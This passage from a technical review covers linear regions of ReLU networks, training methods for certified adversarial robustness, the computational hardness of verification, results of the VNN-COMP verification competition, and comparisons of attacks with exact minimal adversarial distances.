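The comparison reverses when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, where Serra and colleagues prove that a single layer can make more regions than several equal layers with the same total number of neurons. On MNIST images, for example, one layer of 22 neurons can make 4,194,304 regions, while two layers of 11 can make at most 2,449,868. Narrow early layers are the main restriction, because later layers cannot restore the dimensions they remove. Counting regions exactly is hard, but Serra and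 colleagues did it for trained MNIST networks with 22 neurons in two layers. The counts depended on how the neurons were split between the layers, much as the upper bound predicts.

### Typical networks have far fewer

The zigzag needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has when its weights are random, as they are before training. Let N be the total number of neurons, with N at least n. In any sufficiently large cube of the input space, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

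(T·N)ⁿ / n!

where T is a constant. The depth of the network doesn't appear in this formula.

In a network with one input variable, a new region begins wherever the input to some neuron crosses 0. For one neuron's input to cross 0 many times, it has to rise and fall repeatedly, and the bias has to be such that each swing passes through 0. A random bias will meet that condition only if the swings are large, which requires steep gradients.

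The theorem assumes that the weights and biases have continuous distributions, that no bias is too concentrated around any value given the other parameters, and that the neurons' gradients are bounded on average. Wide networks normally meet these conditions before training, but they are not guaranteed to meet them afterwards.

Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions during training. For MNIST, they counted them on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2 for a network of N neurons, fell slightly and then recovered, and never grew exponentially. In a harder test, a network with three layers of 32 neurons was trained to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which more regions would be useful. The network started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training never raised this by more than a small factor. Serra and colleagues' construction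 gives a network of the same shape more than 44 million regions.

These results don't carry over to the full space of images. If a network has fewer neurons (N) than inputs, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable activation patterns. A low count in a plane also doesn't imply a low count in the space around it. For example, ten hyperplanes, each perpendicular to a different axis, divide ten-dimensional space into 1,024 regions but divide any plane into at most 56.

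### Counting regions around an image

A search for the closest adversarial example only has to deal with regions near the seed. Seck and colleagues estimated their number by drawing random points within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 of an MNIST image and counting the different activation patterns. They compared four networks of the same shape, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The figures are averages over 100 test images, and the third column is 2 to the power of the second:

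| Training | Unstable neurons found | Patterns these would allow | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.5 | 24 million | 541 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.05 | 14.9 | 30,000 | 198 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.1 | 7.9 | 246 | 49 |
| Certified, radius 0.1 | 4.3 | 20 | 14 |

The region counts are lower bounds, because sampling misses every region where no point lands. The count also can't exceed the number of points sampled, so a few thousand points could not have revealed millions of regions around the normally trained network. The gap between 541 and 24 million is therefore weak evidence that most patterns are impossible.

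The counts of unstable neurons, which come from 6,144 random points per image, are lower bounds too. Suppose a first-layer neuron has 784 weights of equal size a. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the worst direction shifts the neuron's input by 39.2a. Independent random changes mostly cancel, and typically shift it by only about 0.8a. If the neuron switches after a shift of 5a, it would look stable in the sample, although an attacker could easily switch it. Seck and colleagues adjusted their random points to fill the box better, which should reduce this error but can't eliminate it.

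The differences between the networks are more reliable than the counts, because the procedure and the architecture were the same for every network. Certified training produced about one-fortieth as many detectable regions as normal training.

*Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) gives an upper bound on the number of regions that meet a ball of Euclidean radius r around an image. The algorithm first bounds how much each neuron's input can change within the ball. In the first layer, this bound is r times the length of the neuron's weight vector. In later layers, the algorithm combines the incoming neurons whose affine formula can't change within the ball into a single formula, so that their changes can cancel, and adds up the worst cases for the rest. If the bound shows that a neuron's input can't reach 0, the neuron is stable.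 If C neurons remain, the ball meets at most 2ᶜ regions.

In the seven-region network, only the first two neurons can switch within a Euclidean ball of radius 1.2 around the seed, because the third neuron's line is 2.83 away. The ball therefore meets at most 2² = 4 regions. It actually meets three, because the nearest point of region 010 is the corner (−1, 1), which is 1.41 away.

Zhu and colleagues applied the algorithm to small networks that classified MNIST images, shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, as 0 or 4. The average bound fell and then rose over 20 passes through the training data. Bounds tended to be higher for balls around training images than for balls around random points, which fits Gaines and Bi's finding that regions containing data have more neighbours.

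Researchers disagree about the general trend. Huchette and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who observed that region boundaries move away from training images, and another group, who conjectured that regions near training images shrink. Both could be right at different stages of training, since Zhu and colleagues' figures fall and then rise during training, as Hanin and Rolnick's do in planes.

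### The density of cuts

The number of regions near the data can fall again when training continues far beyond the usual stopping point. Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that this drop was fairly sudden and that the network became more robust as it happened. Patel and Montúfar (2024) set out to explain this in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They measure the density of region boundaries instead of counting regions.

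Their measure, local complexity, adds a little Gaussian noise to every bias, so that each neuron's cut has a random position. The density at an input x is then the expected area of cuts in a tiny ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. Local complexity is the average of this density over the data. It is approximately

the sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x)),

where z(x) is a neuron's input, ∇z(x) is its gradient and ρ is the density of the noise. The sum leaves out any neuron that has no effect on the output at x. A neuron contributes most if its input is close to 0, so that it is about to switch, and changes steeply with x. The formula needs only gradients at sampled inputs, so it works for networks whose regions nobody could list.

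Patel and Montúfar trained a network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity fell and adversarial robustness rose, as Humayun and colleagues had found. The average size of the output's gradient also fell.

Patel and Montúfar prove that if the boundaries between linear regions are sparse near the data, the average gradient there must be small, provided the later layers don't amplify changes too strongly. That amplification can change, however, and they acknowledge that their theorem may not fully explain what happens during training.

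### Training that pushes facets away

Croce and colleagues turned the facet certificate into a training method. Their maximum margin regulariser (MMR) is a penalty that uses the certificate's two distances for each training image x, the facet distance d_F and the boundary distance d_D, with a minus sign on d_D if the network misclassifies x. The penalty is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_F/γ_F) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

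The constants γ_F and γ_D are the distances at which the penalties on d_F and d_D fall to zero. In the seven-region network under ℓ∞, the seed has d_F = 1 and d_D = 3. If both constants are 2, the penalty is 0.5, and all of it comes from the facet, which is closer than 2. Training minimises the usual classification error plus a constant λ times the average penalty.

Pushing away one hyperplane at a time would be slow, so Croce and colleagues average the penalty over several of the nearest hyperplanes and gradually include fewer of them during training.

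Moving the facets away also makes neurons stable, which makes a mixed-integer solver much faster. On a normally trained convolutional MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' program ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images with a limit of two minutes each, so it timed out on nearly all of them. On networks trained with MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes, depending on λ, and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

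MMR was less successful at making the seed's own region sufficient for an exact answer. That region gave an exact ℓ2 distance for nearly every test image on the traffic-sign network mentioned earlier, and for 94.86% on a traffic-sign network with ten hidden layers. The share was about 10% on two fully connected networks for pictures of clothing and below 0.1% on every convolutional network. In most cases, then, the larger regions helped a solver, but an exact answer still required one.

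### Stable neurons and polyhedral envelopes

Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encourages neurons to keep the same state throughout the permitted radius. This addresses the solver's main difficulty more directly, without measuring distances to facets.

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, stopped using the seed's region altogether, because the facet certificate is nearly worthless even in robust networks. Their method starts with a relaxation that gives, for each wrong class j, an affine function uⱼ·x′ + pⱼ that never exceeds the right class's lead anywhere within a radius ε. The set where all these functions are positive is the polyhedral envelope, and no adversarial example within the radius can lie inside it. The distance from x to the side for class j is

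dⱼ = (uⱼ·x + pⱼ) / ‖uⱼ‖_q,

with the dual norm in the denominator as before. If the smallest dⱼ is positive, the network is robust at x to a radius of at least the smaller of dⱼ and ε. Training adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − dⱼ/α) for the sides closest to x, where α is the desired distance.

With ten classes, the envelope has only nine sides, however many neurons the network has. The penalty has no term for facets, but it still encourages stable neurons because the relaxation is exact for them, which allows a larger envelope.

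The table compares these methods on convolutional networks of the same design. The robust test errors are for ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and a range means that only bounds are known. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Croce and colleagues. All figures are percentages:

| Training | MNIST, ordinary error | MNIST, robust error | CIFAR-10, ordinary error | CIFAR-10, robust error |
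|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.91 | 74.0–100 | 24.63 | 91.0–100 |
| Adversarial | 0.82 | 3.0–100 | 27.04 | 52.5–88.5 |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter) | 1.26 | 4.4 | 38.91 | 46.6–48.0 |
| Stable neurons (Xiao and colleagues) | 1.32 | 4.9–5.7 | 38.88 | 50.1–54.1 |
| MMR | 1.65 | 6.0 | 34.61 | 57.5–61.0 |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.19 | 3.6 | 35.38 | 47.9–54.2 |
| Envelope and adversarial | 0.48 | 1.3–1.5 | 26.66 | 43.4–47.9 |

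Small differences between rows mean little, because Xiao and colleagues used the full test sets while Croce and colleagues used the first 1,000 images for the robust errors.

On CIFAR-10, the provably robust training methods from 2018 and early 2019 all lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 to 14 points. The loss can be large on MNIST too. One of the certified networks that Seck and colleagues attacked, trained for a radius of 0.2, misclassified 15.72% of ordinary test images, while the normally trained network of the same shape misclassified 2.05%.

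Liu and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about two points. They attribute this small drop to a penalty that vanishes once the envelope is large enough, so that training doesn't shrink the weights more than necessary. A stronger penalty still lowers accuracy, and beyond a certain strength it also worsens certified robustness.

The method also works best at small radii. Liu and colleagues compared it on a larger MNIST network with CROWN-IBP, which trains on bounds that come partly from interval arithmetic. At a radius of 0.1, the better version of the envelope method had a robust error of 3.52%, against 3.90% for CROWN-IBP. At 0.4, CROWN-IBP had the lower error, 18.58% against 20.12%. More neurons can switch within a larger radius, which makes the affine bounds used to build the envelope less accurate.

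### Do fewer regions make a network more robust?

In Seck and colleagues' comparison, the more robust networks had fewer detectable regions around each image, but this doesn't show that having fewer regions made them robust. A classifier without hidden neurons has a single region, yet its decision boundary may pass right next to an input. Conversely, adding a neuron whose output has a weight of 0 in every later layer cuts regions in two but changes no score, so every adversarial example stays where it was.

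Croce and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect. They trained fully connected networks with the whole MMR penalty and others with only its decision-boundary term, choosing pairs with similar ordinary accuracy. The table shows average ℓ2 distances for 1,000 test images. The certified distance is a lower bound from Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and the attack distance is an upper bound from the Carlini-Wagner attack:

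| Data and hidden layers | Certified, full penalty | Certified, boundary term only | Attack, full penalty | Attack, boundary term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, ten | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, one | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, ten | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Clothing, one | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Clothing, ten | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

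Pushing the facets away raised the certified distance in all six cases. The attack distance rose in three, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The traffic-sign networks did become more robust, because their certified distance with the full penalty exceeds their attack distance without the facet term. In the other four cases the ranges between certified and attack distance overlap, so the true distances could have moved either way, and the facet term may only have made robustness easier to prove. It also raised the ordinary test error in five of the six cases, by up to 1.4 points.

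The late drop in Patel and Montúfar's experiment is harder to interpret, because smaller weights could account for both the sparser cuts and the greater robustness. Patel and Montúfar show that the size of a network's weights limits its local complexity, and they usually measured lower complexity when training penalised large weights more heavily. Smaller weights also tend to make the scores change more slowly, which could make the network more robust.

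Small gradients aren't enough for robustness either, because robustness depends on the right class's lead in score relative to the gradient. Dividing all the output layer's weights and biases by ten makes every gradient of the scores ten times smaller, but it shrinks the lead by the same factor and leaves the decision boundary in place. Patel and Montúfar include the lead when they derive a guarantee against adversarial examples from small gradients, but they prove it only for networks with a single input.

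## How hard is the problem, and how large a network can be handled now?

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can quickly find the closest adversarial example for every ReLU network. Current verifiers can still check properties of some networks with millions of weights in under two minutes, because the hardness results concern the worst possible networks.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

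In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies every constraint in a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. This problem includes deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given ℓ∞ radius.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here an activation pattern can serve as the proof, because solving the linear program for its region confirms the answer. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no such algorithm exists.

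The hardness proof builds logical formulas into networks. Stargalla and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the observation that ReLUs can imitate AND, OR and NOT gates if the inputs are 0 or 1. Take the formula "not x₁, and also x₁ or x₂", which has two conditions. The matching function is

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

Each maximum is 0 if its condition holds and 1 if it fails. So g is 1 at (0, 1), the only solution of the formula, and 0 at the other three combinations.

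Fractions can spoil this. Suppose a formula has the four conditions "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". It has no solution, but at (½, ½) all four maxima are 0 and g is 1. The network therefore also needs a penalty for each variable, such as

p(xⱼ) = max(0, xⱼ) − max(0, 2xⱼ − 1),

which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

The formula becomes a search for an adversarial example if class A always scores 1, class B scores g minus all the penalties, and every coordinate of the seed input is ½. Since g is never more than 1, B can tie with A only where g is 1 and every penalty is 0, and those points are the solutions of the formula. The seed therefore has an adversarial example, at ℓ∞ distance ½, exactly when the formula has a solution. Stargalla and colleagues prove that a similar construction works with a small margin instead of an exact tie.

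This network has only one hidden layer, so depth is not what makes the problem hard.

### Approximating the distance is also hard

Even a rough ℓ1 distance, which would be enough for many purposes, is hard to guarantee. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

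The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to choose as few of d given sets as possible so that together they contain every element. The network has one input per set, and the seed is all zeros. Raising an input above 1 − 1/d selects its set, and the network's output becomes positive once the selected sets cover every element. The smallest ℓ1 change that makes the output positive is therefore the smallest number of sets times 1 − 1/d. An algorithm that approximated this distance well would approximate set cover equally well, and earlier work had shown that approximating set cover well is NP-hard.

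The factor ln n is slightly overstated, because the proof takes n to be the number of elements, while the network also needs neurons for the sets and for computing maxima and minima. Counting these neurons would lower the constant in front of the logarithm, but the factor would still grow with the size of the network.

The result applies to attacks as well as certificates. Multiplying a lower bound by its guaranteed factor gives an upper bound, and dividing an upper bound by its factor gives a lower bound. Neither guarantee is therefore easier to achieve than the other. An attack may still come very close on most images, but no fast attack can guarantee this for every network.

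### Counting regions and limiting the number of inputs

Counting a network's regions is harder still. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Their proof starts from the problem of counting the cells that hyperplanes make, which includes a graph-counting problem as a special case. For example, a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 gives a network with one neuron per edge, whose inputs are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁. Each neuron's state gives its edge a direction. The three inputs add to 0, so they can't all be positive or all be negative, which rules out the two patterns in which the arrows form a cycle. The other six occur. In general, the full-dimensional regions correspond to the ways of directing a graph's edges without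 forming a cycle, and counting these is #P-hard.

For a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one linear piece. With three or more, even approximating the number of pieces to within an exponential factor can be hard. These results matter for programs that list all regions. A search for the closest adversarial example can avoid counting regions by discarding whole groups of them.

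Restricting the number of inputs helps more than restricting the depth. With one hidden layer and a fixed number n of inputs, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, so a program can list them all. However, the exponent of this polynomial grows with n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that such growth is unavoidable in the time needed to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever has a positive output. No algorithm can do this in time ρ(n)·Nᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, where N is the length of the network's description and ρ is any function of n, so the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to n.

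This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The proof uses the equivalent geometric problem of deciding whether one zonotope (a sum of line segments) lies inside another. Given this result, listing regions may be close to the best possible method for a controller with two inputs, but it would take far too long for an image with 784 pixels.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

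These theorems prove that some networks are hard, but not that trained image classifiers are among them. Even networks built from logical formulas can be easy if they are small enough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 such networks, made from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave the correct answer for all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

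Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. One set of problems in the competition comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. The rewritten network is harder to verify, although it has the same adversarial examples. A proof of robustness may therefore be easy to find for one network and infeasible for another that computes the same function.

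### Bounds instead of linear programs

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches a tree of partly fixed activation patterns, as a mixed-integer solver does. But for most branches, instead of solving a linear program, it computes a bound with little more than matrix multiplication, which runs efficiently on a GPU.

To compute this bound, the verifier starts with the right class's lead as an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each unstable neuron's output with a line that lies above or below ReLU over the neuron's range, whichever makes the lead smaller. It then writes that layer's inputs in terms of the previous layer and repeats the step until only pixels remain. The result is an affine function w·x′ + c that is never greater than the lead within the radius. For a ball of radius r around the seed x, its minimum is

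w·x + c − r‖w‖_q,

with the same dual norm as in the certificate from a single region. (Pixel limits can only raise this minimum.)

In the seven-region network with an ℓ∞ radius of 1.4, the third neuron is always off, and the upper lines for the other two are (6/7)(x₁ + 1.4) and (1/7)(x₂ + 1.4). A's lead is therefore at least

4 − (6/7)(x₁ + 1.4) − (3/7)(x₂ + 1.4).

A's lead is 2.2 at the seed and can fall by at most 1.4 · 9/7 = 1.8, so it is at least 0.4 everywhere within the radius. This bound equals the true minimum, and because it is positive, the verifier can complete its proof without solving a program or splitting a neuron.

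The α in the verifier's name is the slope of the line that bounds ReLU from below. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. In the earlier example, two neurons have inputs x and −x, and their outputs add up to |x|, for x between −1 and 1. With slopes 1 and 0, the lower bound on this sum is x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the lower bound is 0, which is the sum's true minimum. The verifier improves all its slopes together by gradient steps.

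The β accounts for the neuron states that a branch has fixed. Suppose the lead is at least 1 − 2x for x between −1 and 1, and the branch requires a neuron with input x to be off, so that x ≤ 0. Without this requirement, the lower bound on the lead is −1. For any β ≥ 0, the term βx is at most 0 in this branch, so the lead is also at least 1 − 2x + βx. With β = 2 this equals 1, which is the best possible bound. The verifier also finds good values of β by gradient steps, and can do this for many branches in parallel.

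It also uses cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude combinations of neuron states across the whole tree. In the seven-region network with a radius of 2, the branch with the first neuron off and the second on contains no adversarial example, because A leads by at least 7 − 3·2 = 1 there. Once the verifier has proved this, it can add the inequality s₂ ≤ s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the two neurons' states, so that it doesn't have to check that combination again in other branches.

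### What remains of the regions

The bound is very close to the formula for a single region. Within a region, the network's map is the product Wₘ₊₁SₘWₘ⋯S₁W₁, where the diagonal matrices Sₖ hold the neurons' states. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced Fast-Lin, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN. Fast-Lin uses the same product, but puts the fraction u/(u − l) on the diagonal for a neuron whose input can range from a negative l to a positive u. If all neurons are stable, there are no fractions and the bound is the region's formula. Each neuron that the search fixes turns a fraction into a 0 or a 1, so each branch comes closer to covering a single region.

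Verifiers no longer compute facets, visit neighbouring regions or work outwards from the seed. They still benefit from networks with few unstable neurons, for the same reason as the older methods.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program, with its own tighter neuron bounds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 version added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a branch that the bounds have already verified and tightens the neuron bounds on the rest. The developers say this cut the problem size and running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

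### Results of the verification competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it gives no answer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

It won again in July 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

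The 94% needs some care, because almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The table shows the share of problems solved on several kinds of network. The last column is for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without any branching:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
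|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 16.5% |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 17.5% |
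| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | none |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | none |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, for which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needs only about two seconds for many of them.

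Branching matters most on the residual networks. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 images robust and SuperSimple proved none. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the benchmark leaves out images that the plain CROWN bound can prove robust.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. All 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network in the table, were solved, while the smallest image networks were the hardest. This doesn't show that any network of VGG-16's size is now manageable, because 18 problems is a small sample and some of them allowed changes to only one pixel.

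A more realistic test uses six convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be provably robust. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no answer for 5% of the 60,000 cases. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and are meant to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | No answer | Possible robust accuracy |
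|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

Either network could be more robust, because the two ranges overlap. The wider network looks less robust if one counts only the proofs.

The competition included 60 problems from these six networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. Of these, α,β-CROWN solved 63%, Vibecheck 55% and NeuralSAT 33%.

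Training has also improved. The standard-width network has an ordinary error of 16.46% and a robust error of at most 33.96%. Both are at least nine percentage points lower than those of Liu and colleagues' envelope-trained CIFAR-10 network from 2019, although the architectures differ.

### A fixed radius is not a distance

Every robustness problem in the competition is to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, so each answer gives either an upper or a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance, but not both.

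Finding the distance takes a binary search over radii. If the distance is between 0 and 0.1, ten checks narrow the range to about 0.0001. The first few are often easy, because most neurons are stable at a small radius and an attack quickly succeeds at a large one. The last few are harder, because they use radii very close to the true distance, where the right class's smallest lead is almost 0 and even a slightly loose bound fails. If the verifier runs out of time on one of them, the search ends with a wider range.

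A 94% success rate at fixed radii therefore doesn't mean that verifiers could find the exact distance for 94% of inputs. A mixed-integer program that minimises the distance needs only one run, but even the best such program in Yuan and colleagues' tests ran out of time on some problems.

### What "exact" leaves out

The proofs behind exact methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Linear programming solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints by a small tolerance, often around one millionth. These errors hardly matter for estimating the distance to a few decimal places, but they matter more when claiming that no adversarial example exists within some radius, because a tiny error can change the label of a point near the decision boundary.

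In an unusual network, rounding can change much more than the last decimal. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding any number between 0 and 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If one layer adds this constant to an input x between 0 and 1 and the next layer subtracts it, the computer returns 0, whereas exact arithmetic would give x. A verifier that combines the two steps algebraically would therefore analyse a different function from the one the computer runs.

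In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited these gaps to find adversarial inputs near points where a complete verifier had declared the networks robust. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used such gaps to build a network with a hidden trigger that Tjeng and colleagues' verifier failed to detect. Very small changes to the weights defeated that trick, but they don't protect against all others.

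One remedy is to include rounding errors in the bounds, which PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Another is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check in exact arithmetic. VNN-COMP's organisers would like to require such proofs eventually.

The competition's rules for checking adversarial examples also changed in 2026. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove that no example existed while another got credit for an example slightly outside the permitted set. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed reference program computes the network's output. If the output misses its target by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that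 the reference program also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on the software.

Ordinary programming errors are another danger. The competition therefore includes SoundnessBench, whose networks contain planted adversarial examples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find. SuperSimple's attack found none, Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer, its only one in the main track.

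Without planted examples, a benchmark can give a good guess the same score as a proof. SobolBox tests many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no sign of a violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof, but the tool got a full score on two sets of problems. On vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 cases were robust, while the next best tool could prove only 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where a strong attack succeeded, so a faulty verifier that always answered "robust" might also have scored 100%. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its perfect score is weak evidence of what it can prove.

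### Smooth activations and attention

Networks with smooth activation functions generally have no affine regions, so there is no region where a linear program could give an exact answer. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, generally lack affine regions too, because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and then apply an exponential function to turn the results into weights.

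Linear bounds still work for smooth activation functions, because two lines can enclose a curve just as they can enclose ReLU. The main difference is in the branching, because a smooth neuron has no on and off states to choose between. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles such functions, instead divides the neuron's input range into intervals.

The function t² shows how splitting an interval tightens the bounds. Between −1 and 1, t² lies between the lines 0 and 1, a gap of 1. Between 0 and 1, it lies between the lines t − ¼ and t, a gap of ¼. Each halving divides the gap by four, so no finite number of halvings removes it. Fixing a ReLU neuron's state, by contrast, removes its gap. For smooth networks, a verifier can therefore narrow the minimal distance to a small range, but generally can't compute it exactly.

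The transformers in the competition are small, with only two or three layers. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tries to use ReLUs to tighten bounds for transformers.

Researchers have applied related methods to language models, but with weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. The method estimates how much the output can change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 lowered that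 share to 40% but produced no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The factor comes from experiments, so the certificates are not proofs. They also don't cover replacing one word with another, which usually changes the input numbers by much more than 0.002.

In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small ReLU network that classifies the list. The permitted inputs for each sentence form a box around the lists for several rewordings of it. A proof covers every point in the box, but the list for a new rewording may fall outside.

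## What have exact distances shown about attacks and defences?

On small networks, where solvers can compute exact distances, a mix of good attacks finds adversarial examples that are on average only 2% to 4% farther away than the closest ones. A single attack often does much worse, and even the mix does worse on adversarially trained networks.

### Checking an attack against the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues checked the Carlini-Wagner attack on a fully connected MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons. The network had about 20,000 weights and classified 97% of images correctly. For each of ten test images and each of the nine other digits, they looked for the closest image that the network would classify as that digit, which made 90 problems.

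Each binary search with Reluplex used the distance of the attack's adversarial example as its initial upper bound. It stopped when the bounds were less than 0.001 apart, so a result of 0.04 could be too high by about 2.5%.

Carlini and colleagues also used the ℓ1 norm, although Reluplex could handle only ReLUs and linear constraints. They wrote each pixel's absolute change |t| as max(0, 2t) − t, which is correct for both signs of t. This added 784 ReLUs to a network that had only 72, and most of the ℓ1 searches on the normally trained network ran out of time. The distances in the table are averages over the finished problems, and the last column averages the improvements on individual problems:

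| Training | Norm | Finished, out of 90 | Carlini-Wagner distance | Exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Normal | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the third row, which covers only six problems, the attack's distances were fairly close to the exact ones on average. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient attack would do much better than projected gradient descent. But on many individual problems, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the input than the one the attack found. The gap can also be large under ℓ2. On the images that Jordan and colleagues display, GeoCert's distances were on average 31.6% lower than the Carlini-Wagner attack's.

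If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for others. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact examples were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the closest example and then settled in a worse local minimum. It found the closest example when given a small initial step towards it, but random initial steps didn't help much. Random restarts, the usual remedy, may therefore not fix these errors.

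### Did adversarial training work?

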